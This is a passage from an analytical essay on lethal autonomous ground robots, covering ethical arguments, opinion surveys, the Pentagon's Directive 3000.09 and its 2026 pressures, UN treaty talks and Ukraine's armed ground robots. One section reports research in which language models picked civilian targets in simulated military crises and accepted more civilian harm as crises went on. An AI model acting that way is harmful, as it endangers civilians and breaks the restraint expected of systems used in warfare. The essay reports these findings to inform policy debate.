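The first premise is too strong if it covers every death. A shell with an undetectable defect may land on a house without anyone being to blame, and few people conclude that armies must give up shells. A weaker and more plausible premise is that an army should not use a weapon that regularly kills people wrongfully without anyone having to answer for it. The list of candidates also omits the officials who tested and approved the weapon, and the state, which can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime.

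The claim about designers is reasonable, but a warning passes responsibility to whoever accepts the risk, usually the commander. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether he can be held responsible. He cannot predict each shot, but he may know how often the machine is wrong. If tests show one error in 100 shots and he expects it to fire 200 times, he has accepted about two wrongful attacks and can be asked to justify them. If nobody has measured the error rate, he is reckless to send the machine. Sparrow's premise holds only if a well-tested machine fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

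The law may still leave a gap, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a merely careless commander might not be guilty of one. The premise that a machine cannot be punished seems right, since switching off a robot may prevent another death but does not punish it.

Arkin replies that signatures and explicit rules make responsibility clear. His team kept most learning software out of the governor so that people could inspect its rules. His argument is weaker for the software that recognizes targets, which usually learns from examples. Investigators could see that the robot followed the rule "attack enemy soldiers" and still not know why it mistook a farmer for a soldier.

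Sparrow's argument is a good reason to require testing, records and a named commander, but it does not justify a complete ban. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians, with someone to blame for each death, and robots would wrongly kill two, with nobody to blame. Rejecting the robots would result in eight more wrongful deaths just so that someone could be blamed. Nobody has shown, however, that robots would perform this well.

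### Can software recognize a civilian?

Sharkey raised the more practical objection that a computer needs a precise description of what it is looking for, and that the law does not provide one for civilians. The law defines a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, and leaves people to apply common sense.

Arkin answers that sensors will improve and that a robot can wait or move closer when it is unsure. Waiting can help it see whether a man is holding a rifle or a shovel, but helps much less in determining why he has the rifle. The certainty threshold does not solve this, because software can be confident and wrong. Even if its confidence scores are accurate, a threshold of 95 percent allows one mistake in every 20 attacks on targets that only just reach it.

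Sharkey's point is strong against robots that search towns for fighters, but it does not prove that software could never do the job. Soldiers also infer intentions from what they see and hear, and they are often wrong. Arkin's argument requires a robot that makes fewer errors than soldiers do in the same situation, but his project did not measure either error rate.

### Easier wars, human judgment and dignity

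The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that robots would make wars easier to start, much as Project Alpha's critics feared. CNAS's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015) argues that armed robots can also prevent wars by raising the threshold for aggression. Its example is the SGR-A1, a robot on the border with North Korea that can identify and attack targets autonomously. This is a plausible reply to Asaro in the case of a sentry, which cannot invade, but a weak one for robots that can cross the border.

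Asaro also argued, in "On banning autonomous weapon systems" (2012), that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. In his view, taking a life lawfully requires someone to consider whether the reasons for it are good enough in that case, as a court must consider the evidence against a particular defendant. A program applies a rule without considering whether the rule makes sense.

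Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people exercise judgment when they write the rules and deploy the machine. Soldiers also rarely deliberate as judges do. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a frightened soldier may fire within half a second. But someone in the crew's chain of command has usually chosen the target and can call off the attack if the situation changes. Asaro's argument is convincing when a person would have the time and information to reach a better decision, but a hurried operator who approves whatever the screen recommends adds very little judgment.

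According to the argument from dignity, there is something wrong with being killed by a machine even if the attack is lawful and accurate, because a machine cannot understand what a life is worth and so treats its victim as an object. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in a 2013 report.

Older weapons are not obviously more respectful of human dignity. A mortar shell does not understand the value of life, and a soldier who kills out of hatred understands it but does not care. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the people spared would have a strong claim against anyone who rejected the weapons for the sake of dignity. The dignity argument is stronger when software picks out individuals because they match a pattern, since each might have had something to say that the pattern left out. It seems weaker for soldiers attacked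 in open battle, who usually get no hearing from a human enemy either.

### What people think of lethal robots

The opinion survey in Arkin's project ran online until October 2007. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. Another 116 had none of these backgrounds and were counted as the general public. The table shows how many accepted the taking of human life by a soldier, by a robot under a soldier's control and by an autonomous robot, averaged over several kinds of warfare.

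| Group | Soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Robotics researchers | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| Military | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymakers | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| General public | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Every group distinguished between the two questions in the debate. Putting the weapon on a robot reduced acceptance by 12 points overall, and letting the robot decide reduced it by another 23. Acceptance also depended on the task, with 85 percent accepting autonomous robots for reconnaissance but only 30 percent for crowd control.

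These percentages do not represent any country's population, because the participants chose to take part, only 11 percent were women, and many had a professional interest in robots. The survey may also overstate support, because more participants quit at the start of the questions about using soldiers and robots in war than at any other point. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that these people were uncomfortable with the subject.

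Two-thirds of the participants wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, which goes beyond Arkin's premise. Seventy-seven percent assigned significant blame for an autonomous robot's lethal mistake to senior military authorities, 71 percent to the designer and 41 percent to the robot. Most participants thought several parties would be responsible, whereas Sparrow feared that nobody would be. Their opinions do not refute him, since he asked whom it would be fair to blame. Sixty-nine percent thought robots would make wars easier to start, which was Asaro's worry.

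Later polls reached broader samples. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, about six in ten people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. About two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half were concerned about accountability. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were more supportive of such weapons if they read that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. A poll that asks about "killer robots" in general may therefore be a poor guide to opinion during a war.

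### Language models and the law of war

Arkin's programmers had to translate each law into logic. Language models do not need that translation, but their reasoning is harder to inspect than a list of rules, which weakens Arkin's reply to Sparrow.

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested whether eight language models would refuse requests that clearly violated the law of armed conflict. Most did, though not always consistently or with a clear explanation. Models did worse at choosing targets in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for which Toby Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 make military decisions in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian objects as targets, Llama about 3.5 times per simulation on average and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Since they were presumably not tired or vengeful, the absence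 of those weaknesses is not enough to keep a machine restrained over time.

Newer models may well do better, and a governor like Arkin's would have blocked any target the simulation labeled civilian. But the labels also made the task easier than a real one.

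## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and the treaty talks

According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to establish who must agree before US forces develop or field a weapon that picks its own targets. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, nor does it require a person to approve every shot, although many people believe it does.

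### Choosing the target and choosing the moment

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

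A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows its software to find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. Suppose an operator marks three gunmen on a screen, and a robot shoots each one when he steps out from behind a wall. The robot is semi-autonomous, even though nobody approved the timing of any shot. If one of the gunmen has dropped his rifle in the meantime, the robot may shoot him before the operator notices.

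The directive does not apply to mines, so the oldest weapons that fire by themselves fall outside it.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop", though the requirement sounds like a demand for one. Judgment over the use of force can also come well before a shot. A commander might check that a valley is empty of civilians, then send a robot to destroy any armored vehicle it finds there between two and four in the morning. She would have exercised judgment before the mission, and the robot would fire without further approval from her.

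The directive confirms this reading by setting out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. That procedure would make no sense if every shot needed a person's consent.

Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In 2026 an official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. That may accurately describe how the department uses AI now, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. The statement is also not true of every US weapon, since Phalanx can fire automatically.

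The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator for more input. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. The directive lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, so the early SWORDS, with its delayed commands, would have had trouble meeting these requirements. But the Pentagon does not demand the lowest possible risk, which the directive notes a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

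### Who has to approve, and who is exempt

Some autonomous weapons must pass a *senior review* before formal development and again before forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapons must also go through the ordinary legal review.

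Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

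The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Critics and supporters agree that the 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new restrictions on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers. The organization also noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. Developers may have had no weapon ready for review, they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or the reviews may have been secret. Whatever the reason, outsiders have had little evidence of how strict the reviewers would be.

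### Three ground robots under the directive

The table applies the rule to a gun robot, a sentry and a hunter. The sentry has three rows because its classification depends on what it shoots at and what its supervisor does.

| Ground robot | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun robot that a soldier steers, aims and fires | Not autonomous | No |
| Sentry that waits for a soldier to choose each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
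| Sentry that shoots down drones attacking an occupied base unless a soldier stops it | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Sentry that shoots intruders unless a soldier stops it | Supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Hunter that searches for enemy fighters and shoots them by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

A gun robot like SWORDS is the simplest case because its operator selects every target. If the Army later added software that let it fire by itself, the modified robot would need senior review unless another exemption covered it. It would need that review even if soldiers rarely used the new mode, because the rule covers weapons that have both modes.

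A sentry needs more care, because "supervised" can mean that a soldier chooses the targets or only that he can intervene. In the second case, he must be able to intervene in time, because the directive requires that operators be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If the sentry fires ten rounds a second and its supervisor needs three seconds to understand the situation and press a button, it will have fired 30 rounds before it stops. That may be tolerable against a drone over an empty field, but it is much worse if the target is a man at the fence who turns out to be a civilian.

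The limit to objects also brings back the problem with Canning's rifle. A developer could claim that the sentry needs no senior review because it targets the intruder's gun, which is an object. This reading is strained, since the sentry would kill the man holding the gun, but the directive does not explicitly rule it out.

The hunter needs both approvals, which the reviewers could lawfully grant if satisfied that it met the directive's standards and the law of armed conflict. How the operator describes the mission may also matter. Since a weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks counts as semi-autonomous, a robot sent after one squad might too, and would then avoid the senior review required for a robot sent to look for enemy fighters in general. Yet both robots would have to pick out people in a street, and the one chasing a squad could easily lose it and find another group of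 men.

### Did the Navy's engineers shape it?

Canning has said that the directive closely mirrors the approach developed at Dahlgren. It does resemble that approach in one respect, since its exemptions for supervised weapons cover attacks on objects but not on people. The 2012 version made much the same distinction.

Canning's proposal and the directive differ in other respects. Canning wanted a person to decide on every attack against people, whereas the directive lets senior officials approve a machine that attacks people by itself. He also wanted machines to be free to search for enemy weapons and destroy them, while the directive exempts lethal autonomous weapons from senior review only when they are used for defense. A robot that searched the battlefield for tanks to destroy would therefore satisfy Canning's rule but still need senior review.

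*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a CNAS commentary, identifies Paul Scharre as the leader of the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. Dahlgren may still have influenced the directive, because Canning had been briefing officials on his idea for years. But the similarity could also have a simpler explanation, since both groups were looking at Phalanx and Patriot, and a rule meant to allow such weapons would naturally favor defense against missiles and aircraft.

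### The rule under pressure in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not released. According to NDTV, the document describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also says that fast wars and enemy advances may require "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI. This is more a forecast than an order, but Pentagon planners made similar forecasts in 2003 without getting them into official doctrine.

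On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not specify how the rules on firing should change, but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots.

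The deadline passed on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. It may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker testing and review could lead to more deaths from friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel US forces or close its airspace to them. This danger, a higher-stakes version of Canning's worry about deception, gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to test thoroughly.

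Congress could put a limit into law, which the Pentagon could not revise or waive by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. But Democrats blocked the Senate version of the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

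Meanwhile, the Pentagon sped up its purchases. On September 30, Hegseth ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The next day, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, directed the service to field autonomous systems faster by fiscal 2028. His list includes support machines for resupply, reconnaissance and breaching obstacles, but also combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles. As in the Army's 2004 plans, "autonomous" could refer to a vehicle's driving, its firing or both.

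That week Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, argued in *We Shot the Wrong People* against letting machines decide in close ground combat. He recalled a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

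The story alone is poor evidence for human judgment, which failed despite unusually good information. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing. He relies more on the difference between the sky and a street, where a crouching child may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. That is a good reason to doubt present machines in such places, but it does not prove his stronger claim that more data and computing power could never solve the problem. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a machine could not have done.

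### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic asked for a contract that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). By the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

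The two sides disagreed about both what the limits should be and who should set them. The administration's position, which Trump's June order made general policy, is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A commander cannot plan an operation around software that its supplier might withhold. Anthropic held that it could refuse to supply its technology for particular uses. The demand for "any lawful use" required a real concession from Anthropic, because neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits fully autonomous weapons and Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the Pentagon's own.

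### What a treaty would let machines do

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The leading idea is a two-tier rule that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross favors banning weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that directly target people. The Stop Killer Robots campaign would also ban any that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

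Of the ground robots in the table, such a treaty would not restrict the teleoperated gun, since a soldier selects its targets. It would permit the sentry that shoots down drones, within limits. It would ban the hunter and the supervised sentry that shoots intruders, both of which the Pentagon's reviewers could approve. Machines could then decide to fire at objects but never at people. Canning proposed something similar, but he would have let machines attack objects much more freely.

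In the latest General Assembly vote, in October 2026, 163 states in the disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. An "instrument" need not be legally binding, and fewer states, around 100, favored binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding ban and restrictions. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

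One argument for a ban is the UN human rights office's warning that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain. Such groups would ignore a treaty, but it could still reduce the number of factories making weapons for them to buy or steal. Verification is a bigger problem, because a robot sentry that needs human permission to fire and one that doesn't may have identical guns, cameras and computers, and an army could change one into the other with a software update. Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them, but to check a rule requiring human permission they would need access to the code or to records of real attacks.

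The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, and talks continued into the next morning. Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cited The Guardian. The countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

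Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument and now have a mandate to write one. But the states that resisted binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as many countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind the armies of states that stayed out, although it might make their weapons harder to sell and defend in public.

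Ukraine, which was using armed ground robots against Russia, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Its position is consistent with that use as long as a soldier chooses each robot's targets.

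## Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most carried supplies to the front, because small explosive drones have made the area too dangerous for trucks. Far fewer robots go into combat with guns, rockets or explosives. Most robots, armed or unarmed, still have a human operator.

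### Who counts the missions

The Ukrainian Defense Ministry compiles the total through DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. A unit logs a planned mission there and later reports the result. According to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, a verified result earns the unit e-points, which it can exchange for drones, jammers and more robots.

This system probably exaggerates the growth. DELTA began recording such missions in December 2025, and 82 units joined within two weeks, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). A unit that joined in the spring may have added trips that it was already making before it joined. The count also seems to cover only successful missions, so it can't show how often robots fail. Still, almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a robot company or battalion, so much of the increase must be real.

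Ground robots in Ukraine mostly do support work. In those two weeks of December, DELTA recorded 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations of wounded soldiers. It is less clear how much fighting the later totals include. The ministry described January's missions as "combat and logistics" in *Over 7,000 missions in January*, but described the same series as only supply and evacuation in *Robots at work* (2026). *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, a New York Times report by Varenikova, gave a total of more than 9,000 missions in March by robots carrying weapons or explosives. The ministry counted 9,072 missions of all kinds that month, so the newspaper probably mistook supply runs for armed missions.

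The ministry does not seem to publish a separate total for combat, but one unit's record gives a sense of scale. NC13, part of the 3rd Assault Brigade, uses robots only for combat. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) reports that it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months, or about 18 missions a month. A hundred equally busy units would carry out 1,800 a month, about 6 percent of October's total. There is no national figure for mine-laying either, but one robot crew can mine up to 200 meters of ground a day, according to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*.

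Claims about evacuation are especially hard to reconcile. National Guard soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) said robots carry out no more than 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations. The 3rd Army Corps, to which NC13's brigade belongs, claims that robots carry out 90 percent of front-line evacuations, according to London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. The corps' figure is a poor guide to the whole front because the corps may use far more robots than other units and may count only the most dangerous part of each journey.

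President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered 50,000 ground robots for the military in April 2026. According to the ministry's statement *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), it had signed contracts for more than 22,000 by around the end of August, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Contracted robots may not have reached the front yet, and public delivery figures are patchy. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is pushing to move all frontline logistics onto robots* reports that one of the military's purchasing systems had delivered 1,028 by late May for about $11.6 million, or $11,300 each. Griessel (2026) warns in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that manufacturers follow no common standard, which makes large numbers of robots difficult to operate.

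### The assault near Lyptsi

In early December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry first. The most detailed account is The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), based on interviews with officers who took part. Their commander gave them a week to prepare. They rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. Ground robots carrying machine guns or explosives then attacked alongside aerial drones for an hour or two.

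One ground robot got stuck in the mud. The others completed their tasks, and infantry moved in immediately afterwards to occupy the position. The officers said they had lost no machines to jamming, which they credited to planning.

The attack needed a lot of people. Fewer than 100 soldiers, including planners and support staff, launched about 30 drones, each with its own pilot. That could be as many as three people per drone, although almost all of them were out of the Russians' reach.

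Accounts of the attack come mostly from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied on a spokesperson who mentioned "dozens" of ground robots with machine guns and gave no date. The officers described about 30 drones in total, only some of them ground robots, so the spokesperson's number was probably too high. The officers are fairly believable because they admitted they had expected to fail.

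### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025, soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade sent several robots towards a Russian trench in the Kharkiv region that Ukrainian troops had already died trying to storm. The robots looked like small garden wagons, and each carried 66 pounds of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one robot drove in and blew up while the others waited. According to Varenikova, who described a video of the attack, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and two soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

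This was probably the operation Zelensky meant in April 2026 when he announced that unmanned systems had captured an enemy position by themselves for the first time. He did not name the operation, and 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested it was one by Khartiia instead. Claims about the first surrender also conflict. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says the first to surrender were three Russians near Lyman in January 2026, but the men with the cardboard had surrendered six months earlier.

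The cardboard worked because a person was watching through a camera and could read it. Sparrow had worried that a machine built to find targets would not recognize a surrender. Soldiers on both sides now have some experience with surrendering to machines. Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to an aerial drone, but these rely on a human operator who understands what the surrendering soldier is doing.

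A human operator does not guarantee mercy, however. In late February 2026, Khartiia troops attacked a school in Kupiansk where Russian soldiers were storing ammunition. Nets over the windows kept out aerial drones, so the Ukrainians used ground robots, one of them carrying more than 500 pounds of explosives. The operators worked from a city far behind the front. One robot fired rockets to drive the defenders from the windows, and two others exploded in or near the building. The school collapsed on at least nine soldiers, according to the Ukrainian commander. One crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. The legality of killing him depends on whether he was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and neither is clear from the published account.

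### The robot that guarded a crossroads for 45 days

NC13's best-known operation was defensive. In the summer of 2025, it used a robot called Droid TW 12.7 in place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads for 45 days. The robot is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun and 300 rounds, and costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. Its operator was about 10 kilometers away. The table shows how people and software divided the work, and what newer software can add.

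| Step | Who did it in 2025 | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The operator | Help the robot across rough ground |
| Detecting movement | Crews watching video from aerial drones | Find people and movement in the robot's own camera images |
| Identifying the target | People, who confirmed the threat before alerting the operator | Suggest what an object is |
| Deciding to fire, and firing | The operator | Nothing, under current Ukrainian practice |

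This is close to the way SWORDS worked. NC13's soldiers steer with game-console controllers. In Verkkouutiset's Finnish report *Robotti piti kiinni etulinjan asemista yli 40 päivää*, one of their officers says that anyone who has played video games can drive and shoot almost immediately, and that planning the mission is the hard part.

The manufacturer, DevDroid, has added newer detection software that could change the operator's role, though the operator would still fire the weapon. An operator who sees a box labeled "soldier" around a man may check less carefully than one who had to find the man himself. But the software could also show the operator a second person he had missed.

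A Ukrainian spokesperson quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) insisted that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. In the same article, the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska said Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill because Ukrainian forces fight in places where children and elderly people still live.

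"Held for 45 days" is also slightly misleading. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, the robot drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. The Ukrainian broadcaster TSN reported that it also needed four hours of maintenance every two days, later reduced to two hours. Somebody or something else therefore had to watch the crossroads at night and during maintenance, which initially took up about 8 percent of the time.

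The spokesperson described continuous surveillance by aerial drones, but LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reported that the Russians attacked in bad weather, when such drones could not see them. Both accounts could be true at different times. If the drones could not see the attackers, the operator had to identify people through the robot's own low camera, the limited view that Shay had objected to in 2010.

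NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that the Russians never hit the robot or realized they were facing one. Many of these details come from his interviews, including one with DevDroid. There is little reason to doubt that the robot fought there for weeks, but the claim that it stopped every attack is much harder to check.

### Operation Vivaldi and the attack of the 28 robots

In September 2026 the 3rd Army Corps announced an offensive, called Vivaldi, around Lyman in the Donetsk region. Its commander, Andriy Biletskyi, declared the operation over on October 14 and said it had recaptured 277 square kilometers. Robots took part on a much larger scale than at Lyptsi. Some carried grenade launchers, fired at Russian positions and then drove inside and exploded. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes heavy drones dropping explosive robots ten kilometers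 behind Russian lines, so the robots skipped the most dangerous part of the drive.

Most of the robots' work was still support. According to the corps, robots carried out about 15,700 missions and moved 3,300 tons of supplies, an average of roughly 210 kilograms per mission, or about what ten soldiers would carry at 20 kilograms each. Robots also cleared mines from 30 kilometers of routes in two nights, which the corps said would have taken two companies of engineers a week.

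Vivaldi is good evidence that robots can help an offensive, but it does not show how much they contributed, because artillery, aerial drones, jamming and secrecy also played a part and infantry took the ground. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, sees the robots as part of a combined force. Biletskyi does too. He still expects infantry to win the war, and he sends robots ahead to protect them.

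On about October 28, two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), 18 each carried two anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. If the number is right, this was one of the largest publicly described robot assaults. It seems to have failed. Russian scouts found the robots, and aerial drones destroyed them.

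This account comes from Russian military channels, which published video of the fight. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by November 6. The Russians had reason to exaggerate their success, and Ukraine had reason to keep quiet about a failure. But Ukraine had also kept quiet at first about the successful attack of July 2025, so its silence proves little. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands.

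Adding robots helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If each of the 28 had an independent one-in-five chance of arriving, five or six would arrive on average, and the chance that none would arrive would be only 0.2 percent (0.8²⁸). But the chances aren't independent when robots travel together, because one scouting drone can reveal the whole group. So the reported result is believable, and spreading the robots out might help more than adding another 28.

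### Jamming, mud and batteries

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a robot uses, so the robot cannot pick out its operator's commands. An attacking robot is vulnerable to jamming because it drives away from its operator and towards the enemy. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter is ten kilometers away and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometer away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the command. A ground robot's antenna is also low, so hills, trees and buildings weaken the signal further.

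Ukrainian crews use relays, some airborne, and Starlink satellite terminals, but they still lose contact with their robots. A fiber-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits the robot's range, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The remaining option is to let the robot drive itself.

Two units claim to have done this first. In late August 2026 the 429th Brigade tried robots with navigation software from the Ukrainian company TENCORE on a combat mission planned to last 17 hours. The software could detect obstacles and judge whether a route was passable, according to the news site Novynarnia, but the company was still working on driving without an operator, a radio link or satellite navigation. In a mission reported in November, a robot from the National Guard's Lava regiment covered nearly 20 kilometers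 without an operator's help. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it.

The Lava robot resembles Donkey, the hypothetical supply carrier of 2002. Its drive was impressive, but someone has to scan each route first, and a new shell crater can make the resulting model wrong. Neither trial let software choose whom to attack. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, Danylo Tsvok, head of the Defense Ministry's AI center, said that AI could automate some of the steps leading to an attack, but that full autonomy was not the goal.

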